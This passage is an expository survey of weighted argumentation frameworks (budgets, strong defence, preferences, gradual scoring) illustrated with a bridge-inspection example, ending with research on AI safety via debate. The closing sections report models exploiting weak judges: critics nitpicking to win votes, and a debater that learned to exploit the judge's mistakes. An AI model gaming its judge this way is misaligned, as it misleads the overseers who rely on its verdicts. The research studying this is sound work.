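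- a attacks b with weight 7. In reply, c attacks a with weight 2 and d attacks a with weight 6.
- f attacks d with weight 5 and e with weight 3. In reply, d attacks f with weight 5 and c attacks f with weight 2.

| Test | Against a | Against f | Does S defend itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defender | Fails: 6 < 7 | Holds: 5 ≥ 5 and 5 ≥ 3 | No |
| Combined defenders | Holds: 2 + 6 ≥ 7 | Holds: 5 + 2 ≥ 5 and 5 + 2 ≥ 3 | Yes |
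| Combined on both sides | Holds: 2 + 6 ≥ 7 | Fails: 5 + 2 < 5 + 3 | No |

Passing either the first or the third test guarantees passing the second, but passing the first doesn't guarantee passing the third, or vice versa. If we replaced every sum with its heaviest attack, all three tests would allow the same admissible sets.

Adding up replies has the same weakness as adding up objections. Seven people who each say that the photograph of the cracked girder is blurred, with weight 1 each, would match an attack of weight 7. The third test also seems wrong for ordinary refutation. *Extending Labelling Semantics to Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (Bistarelli and Taticchi, 2020) explains that this test divides the defenders' strength among the arguments they defend, so two arguments may each have a sufficient defence alone but not together. In the graph, c and d can hold off f's attack on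 either d or e but not on both. Dividing strength makes sense if it runs out, as troops or money do. But showing that the photograph is of a different bridge answers it completely, however many claims it was attacking.

The sharing also means that adding an argument to a set can break the defence of arguments already in it, so we can no longer build the grounded extension by adding whatever the current set defends. Bistarelli and colleagues left the grounded semantics to later work. The problem does not arise under the combined-defenders test, and Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that every system still has exactly one grounded extension.

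### A weak reply no longer rescues, but a weak objection still defeats

All weights are positive, so a defence that passes any of the tests must include at least one reply. Every set that defends itself strongly is therefore also admissible in Dung's sense. Each preferred extension under strong defence then lies inside an ordinary preferred extension, so requiring strong defence can remove credulously accepted arguments but cannot add any.

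Coste-Marquis and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which a attacks b with weight 2 and b attacks c with weight 3. Dung's theory accepts a and c. Under strong defence, the reasoner accepts only a, because a's attack on b is too weak to defend c against b's stronger attack. That weaker attack still excludes b, because nothing defends b against it.

This asymmetry limits what strong defence can do about trivial objections. The tests apply only to replies, not to whether the original objection was strong enough to matter. If nobody answers the objection O about the date, the claim C has no defence and cannot be accepted, even though the attack has weight 1.

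Strong defence does help when two arguments attack each other. In the house example, the argument for buying faces an attack of weight 10 and can answer only with weight 1, so it fails to defend itself. The argument against buying faces 1 and answers with 10. The only preferred extension is therefore {α₂}, and the family gets definite advice without choosing a budget or an allowance. So although strong defence leaves fewer arguments credulously accepted, it can leave more of them sceptically accepted. (The grounded extension is still empty, since both arguments have attackers.)

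The two uses of weights correct different faults, and we can combine them. The next table shows the three bridge cases again, under the preferred semantics. An argument is "accepted" if it is in every preferred extension and "rejected" if it is in none. The three tests of strong defence give the same results here because each attacker has one target and at most one reply.

| Case | Strong defence, α = 0 | Ordinary defence, α = 1 | Strong defence, α = 1 |
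|---|---|---|---|
| Slight objection O (1), no reply | C rejected | C accepted | C accepted |
| Slight objection O (1), strong reply R (9) | C accepted | C accepted | C accepted |
| Grave objection K (9), slight reply P (1) | C and K both rejected | C in one extension, K in the other | C rejected, K accepted |

With an allowance of 1, C is accepted in the first two cases but not in the third, matching the judgments we attributed to a sensible engineer. Any allowance of at least 1 but less than 9 gives the same result. Under ordinary defence, the third case is a tie between {P, C} and {P, K}. The first set has no internal conflict, and the second has a conflict of weight 1 between the serious objection K and its weak reply P. Adding strong defence breaks the tie in favour of K, because P's attack is far too weak to protect C.

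This success is fragile because the whole system shares a single allowance. Suppose we add two arguments about something else, u and v, where u attacks v with weight 1. In the first case the reasoner can now use the allowance to accept either C or v, so the preferred extensions are {O, C, u} and {O, u, v}. C is no longer in both, although nothing about the bridge has changed. Raising the allowance to 2 would put C back in every preferred extension, and so would leaving out arguments that have no chain of attacks leading to C. But when several claims each face a trivial objection, the allowance has to cover all of those objections at once, and an allowance that large may also cover a serious one.

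### A second allowance, for defence

Bistarelli and colleagues also relax their test of defence. They let an attacker's total weight exceed the total weight of the replies by up to a defence allowance γ, provided there is at least one reply. Their test applies in full when γ = 0, while any reply is enough when γ has no limit, as in Dung's theory.

In the graph with attackers a and f, the attacks from f weigh 8 and the replies weigh 7, so the shortfall is 1. The original graph also has two attacks inside the set, each of weight 1, which we left out above. Counting these, the reasoner can accept {b, c, d, e} with a conflict allowance of 2 and a defence allowance of 1.

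A reasoner can sometimes accept more internal conflict in return for a stronger defence, or the reverse. Bistarelli and colleagues alter the smoking debate so that d attacks c with weight 5 instead of 9, while c still attacks a with weight 8. The set {a, d} then has no internal conflict, but its defence against c falls short by 3. In their version e also attacks c, so adding e to the set removes the shortfall but introduces an internal conflict of weight 2. They give no rule for choosing between the two sets and leave it to future work.

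### Choosing among extensions by weight

Weights can also help a reasoner who has too many extensions. Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues, in *Selecting Extensions in Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, leave Dung's definitions alone and use the weights afterwards, to pick the best of the extensions he allows. They propose several criteria:

- the greatest total weight of attacks on the extension's attackers;
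- the smallest total weight of attacks received;
- the greatest difference between those two totals;
- the best defence for the extension's least defended member;
- the best record in contests between pairs of extensions, where the one that attacks the other more heavily wins.

The criteria often select different extensions, as they do in one example with seven arguments and five preferred extensions. Two of these extensions, {a, c} and {b, e, g}, compare as follows.

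| | {a, c} | {b, e, g} |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of attacks on its attackers | 5 | 12 |
| Weight of attacks received | 7 | 9 |
| Difference | −2 | 3 |
| Contests won | 2 | 3 |
| Contests lost | 0 | 1 |

The set {b, e, g} has the better difference and wins more contests, but {a, c} receives less attack weight and never loses. It beats {b, e, g} by 5 to 3 in their direct contest. Coste-Marquis and colleagues consider the rules based on voting theory the most promising. One of these rules subtracts losses from wins, which gives both sets a score of 2. Another looks at each extension's weakest attack on any rival and selects {a, c}.

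Cayrol and colleagues also select extensions by comparing how well each defends the arguments they share. One extension may defend one shared argument better while the other defends a different one better, and some systems have no best extension.

In the house example, most of these criteria would select the argument against buying, as strong defence did. In the bridge example, they make no difference when nobody answers the objection about the date, because {O} is then the only extension.

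### Counting extensions on random graphs

Bistarelli and colleagues tested their two allowances on 100 random graphs of 25 arguments each, using the ConArg solver. Each possible attack was present with a fixed probability and had a random whole-number weight from 1 to 10. They raised the conflict allowance from 0 to 12 and the defence allowance from 0 to 8, and counted the extensions.

The average number of admissible sets rose to 525 and the average number of stable extensions to 21. When they relaxed only one of the two limits, the numbers of complete, preferred and stable extensions changed little. They conclude that small allowances add only a few extensions, close to the original ones, so a reasoner could look through them.

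A second series limited the strongest attack inside a set instead of the sum of its attacks, much like a per-attack threshold. With defence kept strict, permitting all attacks except those of the strongest grade gave about 40 admissible sets on average, and permitting those as well gave 878.5. A per-attack limit admits a whole grade of attacks at once, whereas a sum rises gradually as a set takes in more conflicts.

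These experiments measure how quickly the number of choices grows. The arguments in a random graph have no content, so no extension can be more correct than another. Random attacks also do not represent a debate well, because people in a debate aim their replies at particular objections and the weights presumably depend on the arguments.

### Two hundred and forty reviews of a ballet tutu

Their other test used real arguments from 240 Amazon reviews of a children's ballet tutu. The researchers manually identified 24 arguments for buying it and 20 against, with 58 attacks among them. An attack's weight is the number of times the attacking argument appears in the reviews. For example, "It has a good quality" appears 44 times, so each of its attacks has weight 44.

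| Conflict allowance | Defence allowance | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit (Dung's theory) | 256 |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 22 | 16 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |

Dung's theory gives so many stable extensions because most of the attacks are mutual, as between "it fits well" and "it does not fit". Requiring a full defence leaves no stable extensions. If the reasoner permits no conflict, the defence allowance must be at least 22 for any extension to remain. Permitting a conflict of weight 1 lowers that minimum to 7 and leaves two extensions, and tightening either limit further leaves none.

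This conflict is an example of the turtle problem in real data. Reviewers praised the fast shipping 25 times, and one complained that shipping was expensive. The researchers recorded the complaint as an attack on the praise, and nothing attacks the complaint, so fast shipping is in none of the 256 extensions. The allowance of 1 restores fast shipping and keeps the complaint, which seems right, because shipping can be both fast and expensive.

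The allowance doesn't fix a worse case in the same data. Three mentions of a chemical smell attack the claim that the tutu is of good quality, and again nothing attacks the objection. The claim is therefore missing from all 256 extensions, and also from the final two, despite its 44 mentions. Accepting it along with fast shipping would take a conflict allowance of at least 4. Bistarelli and colleagues chose the allowances to leave as few extensions as possible, not to rescue well-supported claims.

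The defence allowance is 7 because their test adds up attacks. "It is not as advertised", with 8 mentions, attacks both "it is as advertised" and "it has great colors", for a total of 16. The only reply in the final extensions is "it is as advertised", with 9 mentions, which leaves a shortfall of 7. Under the combined-defenders test, there would be no shortfall, because 9 would be enough against each attack of 8. The final extensions differ only on whether customer service was good (one mention) or bad (four). That shortfall of 3 is within the allowance, so the method leaves the question open, although a simple count would have favoured "bad".

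The arguments depend on how the researchers read the reviews. Gabbriellini and Santini used the same arguments and frequencies in *From Arguments and Reviewers to their Simulation*, though they give the number of reviews as 253. They say that they did the coding together and tried to agree, and they recommend that larger studies have several people code independently and then compare results. Nobody compared the accepted claims with the tutu itself, or with later buyers' experience of it. Going from 256 extensions to two makes the answer more definite, but the study doesn't measure whether the claims in those two are more often true.

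## Preferences, reasons and discounts as alternatives to a budget

Budgets, allowances and strong defence all rely on a number for each attack. A reasoner can also ignore an attack because its target ranks higher than the attacker, or because an accepted argument explains why the attack fails. Or the reasoner can keep the attack but let it lower the target's score only a little.

### Ignoring an attack on a preferred argument

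In Amgoud and Cayrol's preference-based frameworks (*On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, 2013), the reasoner ranks the arguments and may leave some pairs uncompared. The reasoner deletes any attack by an argument b on an argument a if a is strictly preferred to b, then applies Dung's semantics to the framework that remains.

Preferences can give the verdict a sensible engineer would reach in all three bridge cases, which no budget could. Suppose the engineer prefers the claim C to the objection about the date (O), and prefers the photograph of the crack (K) to the reply that it is blurred (P), but does not prefer C to K. O's attack on C fails, so C survives O whether or not anyone answers O. P's attack on K also fails, so K stands and defeats C. The method works here because the engineer compares each attacker with its own target.

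Finding a ranking that puts C above O is difficult. Amgoud and Cayrol's example sorts beliefs into layers by certainty and ranks each argument by its least certain premise. This has the same drawback as the fact-based weights of Baldi and colleagues. O is true but trivial, so it would rank very high and defeat C unless someone wrote out O's doubtful premise.

A ranking of arguments is also less flexible than weights on attacks. Let T be the claim that the inspectors met their deadline. The wrong date (O) damages T far more than it damages C. The photograph (K) is a serious objection to C but a slight one to T, since it suggests only that the inspectors may not have finished. To ignore just the two slight attacks, we need C above O and T above K, but not T above O or C above K. In a complete ranking, K would then be at least as high as C, C above O, O at least as high as T, and T above K,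 which would put K above itself. A partial ranking avoids this contradiction by leaving some pairs uncompared, and weights avoid it because each of the four attacks has its own.

Like a per-attack threshold, preferences apply to each attack separately rather than to the total. If the engineer prefers C to each of two hundred small objections, all two hundred fail.

Ignoring an attack can also leave its source and target in the same extension. In one of Amgoud and Cayrol's examples, A attacks B and B attacks C, but the reasoner prefers B to A and C to B. The reasoner therefore ignores both attacks and accepts all three arguments. This is harmless in the wrong-date example, because the date can be wrong and the bridge still sound. But suppose a senior inspector argues that the bridge is safe because it is steel, and an apprentice points out that it is iron. A reasoner who ranks arguments by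 seniority accepts both, even though they contradict each other. In *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Vesic warns that letting an attack fail whenever its target is stronger can have unintended results like this.

Mutual attacks are safer, because the attack on the less preferred argument remains. If the family prefers the argument from subsidence, the only extension contains just the argument against buying. If no argument attacks itself, a complete ranking without ties leaves only attacks from higher-ranked arguments to lower-ranked ones. These attacks cannot form a cycle, so by Dung's theorem there is exactly one extension.

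### When the audience ranks values

Bench-Capon derives the preferences from an audience's ranking of the values that the arguments promote. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that an attack fails if the audience prefers the target's value to the attacker's. If every argument promotes the same value, all attacks succeed and the framework reduces to Dung's theory.

Two audiences can sometimes agree on an argument despite ranking the values differently. In the earlier dispute over taxes, an audience that ranks equality first ignores the objection that a higher tax would discourage enterprise, while one that ranks enterprise first accepts the objection. A reply that the tax exempts new firms also appeals to enterprise, so its attack on the objection succeeds for both audiences, and both accept the tax. If the reply had appealed to equality instead, the audience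 that ranks enterprise first would still reject the tax.

However, a ranking of values doesn't reflect how much of each value is at stake. An audience that ranks safety above cost would ignore the objection that a measure with a tiny safety benefit is ruinously expensive. Kaci and Labreuche's *Preference-Based Argumentation Framework with Varied-Preference Intensity* uses the intensity of a preference to give attacks different strengths. Those strengths might serve as weights for a budget, but summing them would need the same justification as summing any other weights.

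### Giving a reason why an attack fails

Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks allow an argument to attack an attack without attacking that attack's source. The reason a particular attack should fail is therefore itself an argument, whereas neither a ranking nor a budget requires anyone to give such a reason.

In a common illustration, one forecaster predicts a dry day and another predicts rain, so their arguments attack each other. A third argument, that the first forecaster is more trustworthy, attacks the rain forecast's attack on the dry forecast, so the dry forecast wins. Someone could answer that the second forecaster has the better record. Modgil and Bench-Capon apply the same idea to values in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, so that people can argue about how values are ranked as well as use the ranking in their arguments.

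In the bridge example, let M be the argument that a typing error on the cover has no bearing on the findings. M attacks O's attack on C. The grounded extension is {M, O, C}, so the engineer accepts that the date is wrong, accepts the claim, and has a recorded reason for accepting both. One such reason can deal with many objections, since M could attack every attack on C that comes from a complaint about the cover.

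Dismissing the objection about the blurred photograph also requires an argument, L, which might be that the blur is too slight to hide the difference between a crack and a shadow. L attacks P's attack on K, so K stands and C falls. The extended framework therefore also gives the engineer's three verdicts, provided that someone supplies M and L. Without them, trivial attacks still defeat a good claim and save a bad one.

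Someone can also attack M with a quibble, for instance that typists in that office rarely make mistakes. Unless somebody answers the quibble or explains why its attack fails, M falls, O's attack counts again, and C falls. The original problem of a weak attack defeating an argument therefore recurs with M. A budget ends such an exchange by fiat, which is less informative than giving a reason.

Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, set out what it takes for a set S to defend an argument x:

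1. Find every attack on x that no member of S attacks. These are the attacks that succeed relative to S.
2. For each one, find a member of S with a successful attack on its source.
3. If any argument attacks that counterattack, a member of S must successfully attack that argument in turn.
4. Repeat the third step for each new counterattack.

They prove that the grounded extension can still be computed in polynomial time, but some familiar properties of Dung's theory no longer hold. A set may defend an argument that a larger set does not, and deciding whether this can happen in a given system is NP-complete. A preferred extension may also leave out part of the grounded one.

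Their definition also rules out accepting two arguments that attack each other, whatever reasons anyone gives. The family could never accept both the argument for buying the house and the argument against it, whereas a large enough budget would allow them to.

### What a weighted system can imitate

All these methods delete attacks, so weights and a budget might be able to reproduce their results. Dunne and colleagues prove that they can for preferences. For any preference-based system, there are weights and a budget β such that the system's grounded extension is one of the β-grounded extensions.

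1. Take the attacks that the preferences delete, and keep only a minimal set of them whose deletion gives the same grounded extension.
2. Give each attack in this set a weight of 1.
3. Give every other attack a weight of n² + 1, where n is the number of arguments. This is more than the number of possible attacks.
4. Set β to the number of attacks in the minimal set.

The budget covers every attack in the minimal set and no others, but the reasoner may also discard only some of them, which can produce additional extensions. To isolate the right one, we remove every extension already available with a budget of β − 1. The same construction works for a value-based system once we fix an audience's complete ranking of the values.

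This result shows only that a weighted system can represent the answer. It does not help us find the answer, because to choose the weights we must already know which attacks the preferences delete and what extension results.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues claim that a weighted system can exactly match a preference-based one if the threshold applies to the largest discarded weight instead of the sum. They give a weight of 1 to each attack that the preferences delete and 2 to each one that they keep. They also add a self-attack of weight 1 to every argument that doesn't already attack itself, so that no argument is acceptable until the threshold reaches 1. Discarding every attack of weight 1 then leaves the preference-based system.

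But their definition lets the reasoner discard fewer attacks. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z, and the reasoner's only preference is for y over x. The preference-based system has one grounded extension, {x, y}. With a threshold of 1, the reasoner could discard the self-attacks and keep x's attack on y, which gives {x, z}. The two approaches match exactly only if the reasoner must discard every attack that the threshold covers. A preference is then equivalent to a two-grade scale on which all the weak attacks disappear.

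Conversely, preferences cannot reproduce everything that a budget allows. A fixed preference ranking gives one grounded extension, whereas a budget may give several. Some of the extensions a budget allows also cannot come from any preference ranking. For example, if p attacks q, q attacks r and r attacks p, each with weight 1, a budget of 3 is enough to delete all three attacks and accept {p, q, r}. Preferences could delete all three only if the reasoner preferred q to p, r to q and p to r, which is circular.

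Dunne and colleagues also prove that the proportion of preference-based systems with a non-empty grounded extension approaches zero as the number of arguments grows. This result depends on counting partial rankings, most of which leave many pairs of arguments uncompared. Under a complete ranking without ties, the top argument survives every attack from another argument, so the grounded extension is empty only if that argument attacks itself. The result also depends on treating every possible pattern of attacks as equally likely, which is a poor model of a debate.

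The same paper claims that suitable weights can always recover the grounded extension of an extended framework, but this is false if we keep the same arguments. Suppose an engineer's finding of only a scratch, r, attacks the photograph of the crack, K, which attacks C. Argument u says that the engineer examined a different girder, so the finding does not answer the photograph, and it attacks r's attack on K. Argument v says that it was the same girder, and u and v attack each other.

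In the extended framework, the grounded extension is {r}. Nobody has settled which girder the engineer examined, so we can't rely on r's attack to defend C, and we can't accept K either. No weights can reproduce this, because a weighted system can't leave an attack in doubt. The reasoner either keeps r's attack on K, in which case K is out and C is in, or discards it, in which case K is in. Every β-grounded extension therefore contains C or K.

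We can avoid this obstacle by adding arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to turn extended frameworks that include reasoning about values into Dung systems, and a Dung system is a weighted system with a budget of 0.

Budgets are also hard to reproduce in extended frameworks. If x and y attack each other with weight 1, a budget of 1 gives the grounded extensions {x}, {y} and the empty set. Dunne and colleagues try to reproduce this by adding one argument against each attack. The framework requires these two new arguments to attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions do recover the choice between x and y, because one contains x and the new argument that supports it, and the other contains y and its supporting argument. Part of the gap in expressiveness therefore comes from comparing only grounded extensions.

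### Letting a weak objection cost a little

Graded scoring discards nothing and gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. An attack lowers its target's score by an amount that depends on the attack's weight and the attacker's score. Amgoud and Doder developed a broad family of such rules for attacks of varied strength. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026), in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, describe the calculation in four steps: score the attackers, combine each score with the weight of its attack, combine the results into a total, and use it to reduce the target's initial score.

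If every argument starts at 1 and we use multiplication in the second step and addition in the third, one rule in the family is

score(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ w(b, a) × score(b)), summed over the attackers b of a.

An unattacked objection keeps its score of 1. If its attack on the claim has weight 0.05, the claim's score is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. With twenty such objections, the score is 1/(1 + 20 × 0.05) = 0.50.

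Eğilmez and colleagues use a product instead. If every argument again starts at 1, the score of an argument a is the product of 1 − w(b, a) × score(b) over its attackers b. The next table compares both rules with a budget of 0.5.

| Unanswered objections of weight 0.05 | Score from the sum | Score from the product | Claim under a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | credulously accepted |
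| 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 | credulously accepted |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.57 | rejected |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | rejected |

The eleventh objection lowers the claim's score by only two or three hundredths of a point under either scoring rule, but it reverses the verdict under the budget. The budget is just as sensitive to errors in the weights. If each of ten objections weighed 0.051 instead of 0.05, their total would exceed the budget and the claim would be rejected, while its score under the sum-based rule would drop by only 0.004.

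Eğilmez and colleagues wanted this smoothness for online debates. They argue that if one new vote can overturn the outcome, users cannot follow how a debate is developing and trolls can exploit it more easily. In their smoking debate, the irrelevant remark about turtles lowers the main claim's score from 0.39 to 0.35 when votes on attacks count, but to 0.02 when they don't.

The three bridge cases also differ in their scores. We divide the earlier weights by ten, so a slight attack weighs 0.1 and a strong one 0.9.

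| Case | Claim's score from the sum | Claim's score from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Slight objection O, no reply | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Slight objection O, strong reply R | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Grave objection K, slight reply P | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Both rules rank the cases as a sensible engineer would. A slight reply lowers the grave objection's score only a little, so the objection can still lower the claim's score a lot. Scores also break the deadlock over the house. If the attack from subsidence weighs 1 and the reverse attack weighs 0.1, the sum rule gives buying 0.51 and not buying 0.95.

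### How the choice of formula matters

The two rules treat decisive objections differently. Under the sum, one unanswered objection of weight 1 leaves the claim with 0.5, the same as twenty of weight 0.05. Under the product, the single objection leaves it with 0. In *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues call the property that no attack can reduce a score to zero "resilience". They treat it as optional, and suited to debates without formal rules, such as those about capital punishment. It would suit mathematical proofs poorly, because one counterexample should reduce a claim's score to zero.

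Bad objections also benefit from resilience. Suppose twenty objections of weight 0.9 attack the claim, and each has its own unattacked reply of weight 1 that refutes it. Under the sum, every refuted objection keeps a score of 0.5, so the claim gets 1/(1 + 20 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1. Dung's theory would accept the claim, and the product would give it a score of 1. An objector could therefore sharply lower a claim's score under the sum by raising many obviously wrong objections.

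A rule must also settle how many weak objections equal a strong one. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues distinguish three policies and prove that no two of them are compatible:

- Quality comes first, so one strong attacker always does more damage than any number of weaker ones. They give the example of a Fields medallist who disagrees with three students.
- Number comes first, so more attackers always do more damage.
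- Weak attackers can make up for their weakness by their number.

The sum follows the third policy. Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, in *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, make the exchange rate explicit by specifying how many attacks of a given weakness match a strong one. In our example, the rate is twenty attacks of weight 0.05 to one of weight 1. A policy that put quality first would count only the strongest attack, leaving the claim at 0.95 however many of these weak attacks there were.

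Because the effects are not additive, it can be hard to say how much one objection matters. Under the sum, the first objection of weight 0.05 lowers the claim's strength by 0.048 and the twentieth lowers it by 0.013. Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, propose a measure based on Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each objection's contribution over every possible order of arrival. This measure would assign each of the twenty objections 0.025, an equal share of the total loss.

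The 2026 framework of Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex combines scores with Modgil's idea by letting arguments attack attacks and scoring the attacks too. A reason such as M could then weaken O's attack without deleting it. In their experiments, the scores settled in fewer than 20 rounds of calculation, even for large systems.

### A verdict still needs a cut-off

A score is more useful than a verdict for comparing options, following a debate as it develops, or deciding which objection to investigate next. But a score of 0.67 does not settle whether lorries may use the bridge. Eğilmez and colleagues accept that rules which put arguments either in or out may make more sense when people need a clear decision.

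The obvious solution is to accept the claim if its score is at least some cut-off θ. For the sum, this requires

Σ w(b, a) × score(b) ≤ 1/θ − 1.

If nobody has answered any of the objections, each has a score of 1, and the left side is their total weight. A cut-off of θ is then equivalent to an inconsistency budget of 1/θ − 1. A cut-off of 2/3 gives a budget of 0.5, so the eleventh objection in the earlier table overturns the claim under this method too. The product is similarly equivalent to a budget for the logarithmic weights that we used for independent objections.

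The two methods differ once objections receive replies. The cut-off method reduces each objection's strength by as much as the replies weaken it, whereas a budget requires the reasoner to keep or discard whole attacks. With a cut-off of 2/3, the claim about the bridge passes in the first two cases and fails in the third. A cut-off therefore separates passing from failing as sharply as a budget does, but it treats weak replies more sensibly.

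That edge also matters when language models write the arguments. Because of it, removing two attacks reversed Han and colleagues' prediction about drugs in sport.

What the score is supposed to measure also matters. Prakken separates logical, dialectical and rhetorical aspects of an argument's strength, and insists that any graded account should specify which one it models. A score based on votes may measure how persuasive a claim is to a crowd, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to open a bridge. A score of 0.95 means a 95% probability that the bridge is safe only if someone has chosen both the weights and the formula to give that result.

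Some decisions allow more than two outcomes. Brewka, Pührer and colleagues (2018), in *Weighted Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, let users choose their own scale of acceptance. Their example is the review of a scientific paper, which can end in acceptance, rejection or a borderline result. An engineer could similarly open the bridge to lorries at scores above 0.8, close it to them below 0.6, and order a new inspection in between. A small objection could still move the claim across one of these thresholds, but the result would usually be an unnecessary inspection rather than a wrongly closed bridge.

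## Trivial objections in AI debate: what the evidence shows

In the examples so far, an engineer, a family or a doctor decided which attacks to disregard. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which attacks to disregard and who wins. The judge is a human or a weaker model, and may understand the subject less well than either debater. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the debaters, so training can reinforce arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. For example, if a debater can win by pointing out a wrong date on a cover, training will teach it to look for wrong dates.

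### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions whose answers people can't check directly. The game has five rules:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
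5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

The AI debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that trains against a copy of itself should learn to be honest, because its opponent would expose a false answer. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Bob's reply defeats the objection and restores Bali as an option, just as in Dung's chains of attacks. The debate ends when one side believes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

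All the relevant arguments and counterarguments form a tree that is far too large to show to a judge. A debate follows a single path through it, so the debaters never mention the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are strong, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

### Narrowing to one disputed step

Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number. The judge can't count them, but can add and test whether a single number is prime.

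1. Alice gives the total and the count for each half of the range.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part.
4. They continue until only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

A range of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues prove that ideal debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, even with a judge limited to polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, including many that seem to need exponential time. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, since human judges aren't algorithms.

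They also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice and Bob narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check, perhaps without knowing what all the words mean. If the inference is valid, Alice loses. She can't move on to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is. This commitment prevents the endless series of quibbles that Dung's theory allows an objector to raise.

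### Why a single flaw is enough

In this kind of debate, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. But in competitive debates between people, a speaker loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues need the single-flaw rule to keep debates short, because answering every argument would mean exploring the whole tree of arguments.

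The rule is right for a proof, because one invalid inference leaves the conclusion unproved however good the other steps are. In a weighted system, the attack on that inference should have a weight greater than any inconsistency budget.

But the same rule is too harsh when a claim rests on several pieces of evidence, none of which is essential. Irving and colleagues recognise this and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Someone defending the bridge inspection could say at the outset that the findings are reliable but the paperwork may contain slips, so the wrong date would not refute their case. Irving and colleagues also warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the approach would need testing.

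They also suggest having one debater summarise how the evidence combines and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases.

The outcome also depends heavily on what the judge is told to reward. One proposed instruction is to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The objection about the date is true but not very useful, so it should lose. Another proposal is that judges punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. Under that instruction, a debater with the right answer could lose because of a misleading remark about something minor.

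### Critics that find more bugs also nitpick more

No published debate experiment appears to have isolated the effect of trivial objections. A direct test would add a true but unimportant objection to a set of correct claims and count how many verdicts changed. The nearest evidence comes from studies of what AI critics write and the mistakes their judges make.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, separated serious criticism from minor criticism. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then rated critiques on whether they caught the known bug, whether they missed anything severe, and whether they contained "hallucinated bugs or any nitpicks". The last rating combines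 two faults, since a nitpick is true but petty and a hallucinated bug doesn't exist.

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug, and the more likely it was to include a nitpick or an invention. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest value of

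quality score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models. CriticGPT nitpicked and invented bugs less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than human reviewers. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted some of its comments, and they nitpicked and invented bugs less than CriticGPT alone but more than reviewers working without it.

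In the study, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, and when it reported a problem, another person looked at the answer and the critique together. In 24% of cases, this reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critiques evidently changed people's minds, probably for good reason in many cases, although we can't tell how many of the lower ratings were deserved. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewers did not think the critic had found anything that serious, so people can dismiss many of a critic's complaints, at least when they have time to inspect the work themselves. The study didn't measure how often a nitpick makes someone reject good code.

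### A critic that earns its reward by winning

The contractors who rated CriticGPT had instructions to favour critiques without nitpicks. A critic in a debate, by contrast, gains whenever the judge sides with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied what such a critic learns to do.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, one model played both Alice, who answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

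Debate modestly improved Alice's accuracy on new problems, which peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without a critic and 77.3% when her rewards came from the correct answers. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak when she trained with a critic, but fell later in training without one as she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Bob learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. Kenton and colleagues report that the nitpicks sometimes earned a fraction of the reward but "rarely" won a majority of the votes.

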